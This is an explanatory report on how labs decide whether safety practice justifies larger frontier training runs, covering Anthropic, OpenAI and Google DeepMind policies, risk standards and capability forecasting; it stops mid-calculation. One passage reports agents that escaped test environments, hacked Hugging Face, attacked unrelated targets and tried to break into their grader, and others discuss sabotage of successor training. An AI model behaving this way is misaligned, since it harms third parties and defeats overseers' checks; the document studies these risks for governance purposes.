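# Responsible Scaling of Frontier AI Training Runs: Judging Whether a Lab's Safety Practice Justifies a Larger Run

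## What is decided when a lab scales up a training run

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) build general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by training them on huge amounts of data using many computer chips. A frontier training run is the training of a model meant to match or exceed the most capable existing models. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carry out such runs, and the computation used in the largest ones has grown several-fold a year since 2010. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and some of the added capabilities are dangerous, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computers.

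Before a company starts a larger run, someone has to decide whether its safety work is good enough to justify it. "Responsible scaling" usually means that a developer moves on to more capable models only while its protective measures keep up with what the models can do. Most published rules of this sort concern the release of a finished model, but the decision to train comes months earlier, and a good deal can go wrong in between.

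### How a frontier model is made

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect and filter data. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects the model's mistakes by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

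Post-training makes the base model useful. One main method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks, such as working code, and penalise the rest. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They also save copies of the model partway through training, called checkpoints, which they can test before continuing.

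Once the model is finished, the company that built it often starts using it before the public has access, for instance to write code or run experiments. Outsiders know little about this internal deployment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among the main gaps in the evidence. Public release is usually through a website or a paid programming interface, and sometimes as a download of the weights.

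The word "larger" can mislead, because a developer could repeat last year's pretraining at the same size and still end up with a much more capable model. In the year or so before that review appeared, improvements came increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the post in which the research group METR set out the idea, defines scaling to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as size.

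### Where someone can still say no

A company can refuse to go further at several points, which differ in how much it would lose by stopping and how much risk it has already taken on.

| Point of refusal | What refusing costs | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Idle chips; time lost to competitors | Nothing: there is no new model to steal or misuse |
| At a checkpoint | The same, though training can resume from the saved copy | A partly trained model exists, and thieves could take it |
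| Before internal deployment | The whole training budget, with no return; researchers go without a better assistant | The full model exists and may have acted in training and tests |
| Before public release | Revenue | Staff may have relied on the model for weeks |
| After release | Customers lose a service; nobody can recall downloaded weights | The public has used the model, well or badly |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the start of 2026. By the end of training, a company has spent most of that and earned nothing from the model, so the financial pressure to continue is strongest when the test results arrive. Before pretraining, the pressure is weaker, but there is no model to test and little is known about how the run will turn out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief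 scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that large training runs "are experiments, and we are sometimes surprised by their results". A company that refuses before pretraining therefore spends the least but has to rely on a forecast, while one that waits for test results has better information but has already run much of the risk. Anthropic made the early kind of refusal when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

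Refusing a larger run can also make AI less safe. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in early 2023, that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Pachocki gives the example that researchers could not monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour until there were models that reasoned in writing. He also thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in both arguments, but the example is fair, and it means that a judge cannot treat delay as free of risk.

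### Measuring the size of the step

Raw computation understates how far a run goes beyond its predecessor, because algorithms improve too. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, which allows a comparison between runs of different years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives estimates for both parts. The physical computation in notable frontier runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, while the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. The two multiply:

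4.5 × 3 = 13.5

A run one year later is thus equivalent to a run with 13.5 times the computation under the old algorithms. After two years at the same rates, the factor is about 180. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training improvements multiply the gain by another three each year, which would bring the yearly factor to about 40.

On these numbers, a lab that bought no new chips would still scale up threefold every year, and a limit on hardware alone would not restrict that part of the growth.

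For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval for annual growth in physical computation runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times, so the product could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 35 even if the threefold figure for algorithms were exact. That figure is also disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that many measured efficiency gains may come from the growth of computation itself, since some innovations improve efficiency only at large scale, and that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on which older model serves as the reference. If so, the two factors are not independent, and multiplying them as if they were gives false precision. Effective compute is precise enough to distinguish a twofold step from a hundredfold one, but probably not a tenfold step from a fifteenfold one.

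### Harm before release

A model can do damage even if its developer never releases it. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) separates the risks of possessing a model from the risks of deploying it. Theft is the most obvious risk of possession, and a promise not to release the model does not address it. An intruder can copy the weights, and anyone with the copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or limits on use. METR concluded that a developer needs strong information security before it is safe to build a model that could help someone make biological weapons, and that a developer without such security should avoid making further models of that kind.

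Models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, can also cause harm by their own actions. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to one boundary, against manipulating people, but went against the spirit of other values they had learned in training.

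Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. This is a guess from the head of a rival company, though he adds that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic too. The incident alone shows that the testing period carries its own risks.

The third danger is harder to see from outside. As soon as a company has a new model, it can use it to help develop the next one. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build its own successors, and Pachocki expects the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development". If they are right, even an unreleased strong model shortens the time available to prepare safeguards for its successor, and rules that apply only at public release would not address this.

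### Where the question came from

In a statement in early 2023, OpenAI wrote that independent reviewers might "at some point" need to examine plans for a new system before its training began, and that the leading developers might need to agree on how fast their training computation could grow. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, quoted the passage about review in its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and replied, "That point is now." The letter called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but did not call for a pause on AI development in general. More than 31,000 people signed it.

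Amodei now wants a slower pace but still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the time, since that year's models were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. One can accept this and still think the letter was right to raise the question of who should review a run, and when.

Specialists agreed with one another more than the public argument suggested. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to rate fifty statements about what leading labs should do, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of those 51, 94% agreed that labs should assess the risks before training a powerful model, and 92% that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. About 80% wanted labs to increase the computation in their largest runs only gradually,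 and 78% wanted them to register large runs with a government body. Of the 36 who rated a statement on internal deployment, 78% agreed that labs should treat it much like external deployment.

A one-sentence principle is easy to agree with, and the researchers had picked their experts by hand, so the breakdown by employer is more informative. On a scale from −2 to 2, the 25 respondents from labs gave pausing a mean score of 1.36, compared with 1.91 for everyone else, although lab staff were more favourable across the fifty statements overall. With so few respondents, the difference was not statistically significant for any individual statement.

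The survey left its trigger, "sufficiently dangerous", undefined. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a way to fill this gap in September 2023. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer states in advance what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling until the protections improve. METR said such a policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The pause has no fixed length and may never happen. Anthropic, which credited METR with originating the idea, had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlights the company's commitment to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic has since revised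 the policy.

Other companies followed with policies under other names, and "frontier safety policy" is now the general term for a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve policies contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development, but only six contained both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. A company can therefore have a policy without having said when it would stop a training run.

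METR never expected voluntary policies to be enough. Pachocki now wants them to become widely mandated safety standards that labs must meet to continue development, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

### What a judge of a run has to answer

The judge may be a company's leadership, an outside auditor or a regulator. Each faces much the same questions, and the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

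1. How much risk may the run carry, and compared with what? METR left room for a developer to continue scaling unsafely, and to say so openly, if the dangers from its competitors were unacceptably high. Whether that exception is legitimate changes every later answer.
2. What will the larger model be able to do, given that nobody can test it yet?
3. What do tests of the existing model reveal about its abilities and its behaviour?
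4. How far does the lab's way of working change the risk? Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they are willing to hold it back.
5. Can anyone measure a lab's safety culture well enough to give it weight in the decision?
6. Does the developer's written argument that the run is safe hold up against its own evidence?
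7. If the run goes ahead, who may use the model first, and what must each group's experience show before the next group gets access?
8. If the case fails, who has the power to stop or delay the run, and what must change before it starts again?

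## How much risk a larger run may carry

An estimate of risk is of little use without a standard to compare it with, and there are three candidates. An absolute limit caps the chance of serious harm from a developer's own models, whatever other developers do. A marginal limit caps the harm that those models add to what other developers' models would cause anyway. A risk-benefit standard sets no cap and allows the run if its expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. A run can pass under one standard and fail under another. The choice became a practical matter in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and stopped promising to meet an absolute limit regardless of what its competitors did.

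### What a lab would have to show

Suppose a planned model might help someone build a biological weapon. Under an absolute limit, the lab has to estimate how many people would try to misuse or steal the model, how much it would help them and how often the safeguards would fail. It then has to show that the resulting chance of a catastrophe is below the limit. The limit applies even if attackers could have used a rival's model instead.

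Nobody can calculate such a chance with much confidence, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) instead pairs each capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability, with required safeguards meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Outsiders can check safeguards more easily than probabilities. The drawback is that the choice of safeguards contains an unstated judgement of how much risk is acceptable.

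Under a marginal limit, the lab has to compare two worlds:

marginal risk = total risk with the lab's model − total risk without it

Suppose attackers using rivals' models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe next year. The new model would create a 1.5% chance if it were the only model. But most people who would misuse it would otherwise misuse a rival's, so adding it raises the total only from 2% to 2.2%. Its absolute risk is 1.5%, and its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. To defend the marginal figure, the lab needs to know how capable and how well protected its rivals' models are, which rivals don't fully disclose. It also has to predict how rivals would react to the new model, which is even harder.

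To weigh risk against benefit, a lab must compare possible cures and possible catastrophes on one scale. The lab making this comparison collects the revenue, while the public bears most of the harm. This method can also justify almost any risk if the promised benefits are large enough. To be consistent, a lab that subtracts the harm its rivals would cause anyway should also subtract the cures its rivals would find anyway. If a competitor will have a similar model four months later, most of the benefit the lab can claim comes from those four months.

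### From a promise to pause to a split policy

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The promise to pause applied to training as well as release, but Anthropic was still writing the policy, which it described as "building the airplane while flying it". It had defined only ASL-2, for its models at the time, and ASL-3, for the next level of risk, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

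Anthropic loosened several details over the next two years. In October 2024 it dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer between its current models and the next threshold, saying the science of testing was too immature to determine what the buffer should be. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define tests for the next level in advance. In May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Its reason was that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by an employee. This reason is plausible, but the company narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it.

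Version 2.2 kept Anthropic's central promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, changed the policy's structure by separating what the company plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, keeps this separation and covers four thresholds.

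| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Apply protections of at least that strength to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security good enough to stop most of them from stealing the model |
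| AI has enough access and ability to sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates research, or dramatically speeds it up | Research into stronger security; central logs of all critical AI development; regular tests of the models' behaviour; outside review | A strong argument that even users backed by leading states, and malicious insiders, won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |

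Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. The gap between its plan and its recommendations is widest for the most capable models, those at the threshold for automated research, where it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

### Why one company might refuse to bind itself

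Anthropic's main argument for the split is that developers face a collective action problem, in which each one's best choice depends on what the others do. The risk to society comes from all of them together, so if one pauses to build safeguards and the rest continue without strong protections, the total risk may hardly fall. The least careful companies then set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its leading models and much of its ability to do safety research. If one company promises to meet an absolute limit regardless of what the others do, it could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

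Anthropic gave two further reasons from experience when it announced version 3.0. One was that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic adopted the stronger safeguards anyway, but it could not persuade other companies or governments to act on evidence that it found inconclusive itself.

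The other reason was that a single company might not be able to meet the levels above ASL-3, though one had managed ASL-3 itself. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that its own top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy and that it preferred to admit the problem openly.

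### When Anthropic must still delay

Appendix A of the current policy contains the remaining firm commitments to delay, all of which depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and will delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch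 up, but not necessarily to delay.

No commitment covers the case where rivals are close behind and careless. The omission is deliberate, since the collective-action argument was about this case, but the case also fairly describes an ordinary race. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix, and version 3.1 made that possibility explicit in April 2026.

The treatment of doubt has also changed. Version 2.2 required stronger safeguards when there was too little evidence about a model, whereas Appendix A lifts the commitment to delay if evidence about competitors is lacking. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios holds and will have to use its best judgement. Because the industry is secretive, this will probably be the case most of the time.

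The policy requires extra approval for decisions that rest on marginal risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report assessing its models and safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report and then inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help choose its directors. If the argument that competitors would cause much of the harm anyway plays a major role in a decision to move forward, the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

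When the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies even partly on this argument, it must also write down how its models and protections compare with its competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and push for regulation. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. So the company could publish a finding that its models are dangerous and still continue scaling, which is roughly the exception METR allowed for in 2023.

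Two things weaken this check. First, the approval applies to a periodic report whose timetable isn't tied to the start of pretraining, so a run can begin between reports. Second, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

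Just before Anthropic's stock market listing, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That part is almost certainly the threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed across versions of its prospectus. Anthropic first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment filed on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

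A model can cross a capability threshold without exceeding a limit on risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The determination brings Anthropic's plans for this threshold into force, including the security research, the central logs and the outside review, but it does not by itself require the company to stop training. It may satisfy half of the first scenario in Appendix A, since Anthropic now expects to build models of the kind the appendix covers. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, and Anthropic could hardly claim to have that while OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development.

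The old policy, version 2.2, had a similar threshold, for AI that could dramatically accelerate the rate of scaling. At that point it required, at a minimum, security that could protect the weights from theft by states. The two definitions differ in detail, so a model that crosses the new threshold might not have crossed the old one at the same time. But Anthropic no longer requires this level of security of itself for such a model. It now recommends it to the industry and plans to do research towards it.

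Later that month Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run. According to Rojas, Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they act as their developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. This is real restraint, and it applies to training itself, but it is discretionary. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, whereas a rule would have required it to wait until the security was good enough.

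### When OpenAI and Google DeepMind would stop development

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework requires a model with High capability to have adequate safeguards before deployment. Only models with Critical capability also need safeguards during development, and OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. On paper, this is a firmer rule about training than anything in Anthropic's present policy, because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. But it takes effect late, at least for AI that improves itself, where one of OpenAI's definitions of Critical is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress.

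OpenAI also left itself an exception, under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which adds a marginal test to an absolute one.

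Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives a less definite answer. In the first version, published in May 2024, the company said it would pause further deployment or development, or add protocols, if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. The September 2025 version described formal safety reviews before external launches of models that reach a critical capability level, and extended them to large-scale internal deployment of models that could speed up AI research. These reviews happen just before deployment, so they can catch a dangerous model inside the company but don't determine when its training should have stopped.

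Someone comparing the three labs would find that OpenAI has the clearest stopping rule, that Google DeepMind's most specific checks apply at the point of use, and that Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what its competitors are doing.

### Whether the change was justified

A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive. Anthropic made its promise in 2023, when the thresholds were distant, and withdrew it before the situation meant to justify the withdrawal had arisen. Critics can reasonably conclude that the promise never constrained the decision it was written for. The new duties are largely to investigate and publish, which doesn't stop a company from training the next model if it remains free to continue whatever it finds. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, and that its core business plan is to have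 AI improve AI, since it tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that a promise no company could keep offers little protection. If security against state attackers is impossible without a government's help, a lab that has promised it must stop alone, break its word or quietly redefine the requirement. A plan the company can achieve, with public goals and public grading, may get more safety work done. Anthropic has some evidence that this works. Having to comply with ASL-3 led it to build better filters against biological misuse, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first RSP. A voluntary practice can also serve as a model for regulation even if a lab is able to break it.

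The evidence about ASL-3 also supports the critics. Anthropic had to have those safeguards in place to launch models, but the goals that replaced such requirements are, in its words, "not hard commitments". The company's success with a binding rule is therefore weak evidence that non-binding goals will work as well.

The collective-action argument shows that an unconditional pause by one lab could be futile or counterproductive, but not that the lab should continue whenever it is unsure about its rivals. Anthropic could have kept the absolute limit as the default and required proof that a pause would backfire before making an exception. The current policy instead requires proof before Anthropic is obliged to delay.

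### Five labs under a marginal limit

A hypothetical example shows what happens when every lab reasons this way. Suppose that five labs each plan a larger run, and that each run adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A regulator allows each lab a marginal risk of up to 0.5 points. All five pass, and together they add

5 × 0.3 = 1.5 percentage points

which is three times what the regulator allowed any one of them. (If the risks are independent, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.49%, so simple addition is close enough.) Had the regulator set a limit of 1 point for the whole industry and divided it equally, each lab would have had 0.2 points and all five would have failed. The total also grows with the number of runs. If every lab trains two such models in a year and the limit applies afresh to each, the labs add 3 points without anyone breaking the rule.

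The result is worse when the dangers overlap. If any one of the five models would be enough for an attacker, the chance of a catastrophe might be 1.5% whether one model exists or five. Each lab could then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, because removing that lab alone would change nothing. Even the strictest limit on marginal risk would not stop any of them, although removing all five would eliminate the whole risk.

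In the case where the risks add up, one lab might claim that its presence makes the other four safer. Amodei makes a similar case for Anthropic in the second part of his essay on pacing. He argues that a careful company can lower the whole industry's risk through a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety methods and compete for the staff and customers those methods attract. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

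The verdict on the lab now depends on what the other four labs would have done without it. In every row below, each lab carries 0.3 points of risk in the actual world. The rows differ only in what they assume would have happened without the first lab.

| Effect of the lab's presence on each of its four rivals | Its own risk | Its effect through rivals | Net marginal risk | Verdict at a limit of 0.5 |
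|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Passes |
| Lowers risk by 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | Passes, and makes the world safer |
| Raises risk by 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.7 | Fails |

Small effects on rivals' risk are enough to change the answer. The lab offsets its own risk if it lowers each rival's by 0.075 points, a fifth of the original 0.375. It exceeds the limit if it raises each rival's risk by more than 0.05 points. Nobody can measure such differences, because nobody can observe what the rivals' risk would be without the lab.

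Even the direction of the effect is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing towards superintelligence to set an example leads its rivals to race too, as well as to follow the example. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers Anthropic's practices far from adequate, and he points out that a lab can set an example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying that the leading company has more influence but that being ahead also accelerates the field. The spread of safety policies after 2023 is some evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show how much risk those policies removed or how much the competition added.

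The lab benefits from a favourable answer, so it should have to supply the evidence. Without that evidence, a judge should give the lab no credit for its rivals' behaviour. Even a true claim would leave the larger problem, the total risk to the public, in place. Each of the five labs could be right that its presence lowers the total if the risk would be 1.6 points with any one of them gone, yet the public would still face a risk of 1.5 points.

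## Predicting what the larger model will be able to do

To apply any standard of risk before a training run, a judge has to forecast the model's dangers from smaller models, earlier models and the size of the planned run. Developers can forecast very well how accurately the model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting whether it will be able to help design a pathogen or break into a bank.

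### From computation to loss

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and a number called the loss measures how far off its predictions are. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows. Researchers call this curve a scaling law, and a common form is

L(C) = c + a × C^(−b)

where C is the computation and c is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The developer finds a, b and c by training small models and fitting the curve to their results. As an illustration, suppose that c is 1.7, b is 0.15 and the present model's loss is 2.0. Ten times the computation multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. That part shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, and the loss falls to 1.91.

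The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a large-scale test of the method. OpenAI fitted a curve of this kind to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

### From loss to abilities

It is hard to say what a model with a loss of 1.91 can do that a model with a loss of 2.00 can't. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses are a tiny share of that text, so a model could become much better at them with hardly any effect on the average. Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever the developer adds later through reinforcement learning and software tools.

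Many dangerous tasks have a lot of steps, and one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. If an attack takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8%, and at 99% in about 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many apparent jumps in ability come from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer measures show steady progress. Forecasters can therefore try to track the reliability of single steps. Steady progress is less reassuring to a judge, because a real attacker needs all 50 steps, so the danger can jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly.

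In its report, OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The predictions were good for most levels of difficulty, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Dangerous abilities tend to resemble these omitted problems, because small models almost never succeed at them and so there is no curve to fit.

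Later studies have given mixed results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues trained a series of small models using about 1% of the computation used for the two larger models they wanted to predict. They forecast each larger model's loss on a task, and then its accuracy from that loss. On four multiple-choice tests, their forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), after re-examining existing data on how task performance scales. A simple trend fitted well in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

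In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues extrapolated a general skill rating from models' release dates and converted it into scores on particular tests. They predicted that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and that agents with only basic tools and prompting would solve 54%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November 2025, so the 87% forecast was somewhat high. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts is several times that error, which suggests that a forecast needs to specify how much work will go into getting the best out of the model.

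A model's abilities are easier to predict when the increase in scale is small. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task to predict how soon larger ones would gain the ability. In some cases they could tell whether models trained with up to four times the computation would have it. Early safety policies used a similarly modest range.

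### Test intervals and safety buffers

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, limited how far ahead forecasts had to reach because they were weak. It required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress. By version 2.1 (2025), Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. The company used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no good way to measure the effect of those improvements.

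Suppose that a lab has fully tested a model with 1 unit of effective compute and plans a run of 10 units. It has to test a checkpoint at 4 units. The rest of the run multiplies effective compute by

10 ÷ 4 = 2.5

which is less than four, so the finished model doesn't trigger another full assessment unless six months have passed or the Responsible Scaling Officer asks for one.

Whether this is safe depends on the safety buffer. The lab sets its warning threshold below the dangerous level, so that safeguards take effect early. Anthropic's original buffer was sixfold, meaning that a model should reach the threshold with a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

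| What the tests find | With a sixfold buffer | With no buffer |
|---|---|---|
| The model at 1 unit only just stays below the alarm | Danger begins above 6 units | Danger could begin just above 1 unit |
| The checkpoint at 4 units trips the alarm | The run can stop with a factor of at least 1.5 to spare | The checkpoint is already dangerous |
| The checkpoint at 4 units only just stays below the alarm | Danger begins above 24 units, so the run can finish | Danger could begin before the run ends at 10 units |

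The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests. With a buffer of 6x effective compute and a test at every 4x increase, the margin is a factor of 1.5. Effective compute is too rough a measure for a margin that small, since an error of 1.5x would use up all of it.

Faster progress also shortens the time the buffer provides. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes a little over six months and a sixfold increase about eight. If progress is twice as fast, the lab has about three months between tests and a buffer of about four months.

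After Anthropic gave up the fixed buffer, version 2.1 of its policy instead required a judgement that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available post-training methods. For automated AI research, the policy also kept an early warning sign, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic considered the more dangerous abilities ruled out until a model could do those tasks. It would then start testing for the full threshold and aim to have the stronger ASL-3 security in place or nearly so.

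The current version, 3.4, bases reporting duties on the calendar and the use of models. Besides its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. Planning a training run triggers no such duty. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes it harder for outsiders to check a forecast against a result the company named beforehand.

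### The threshold for automated AI research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides two ways to cross the threshold for automated AI research. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.
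- It is plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research, rather than from more staff or more chips, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the ordinary gain is

3 × 3 = 9

and two such years in succession give

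9 × 9 = 81

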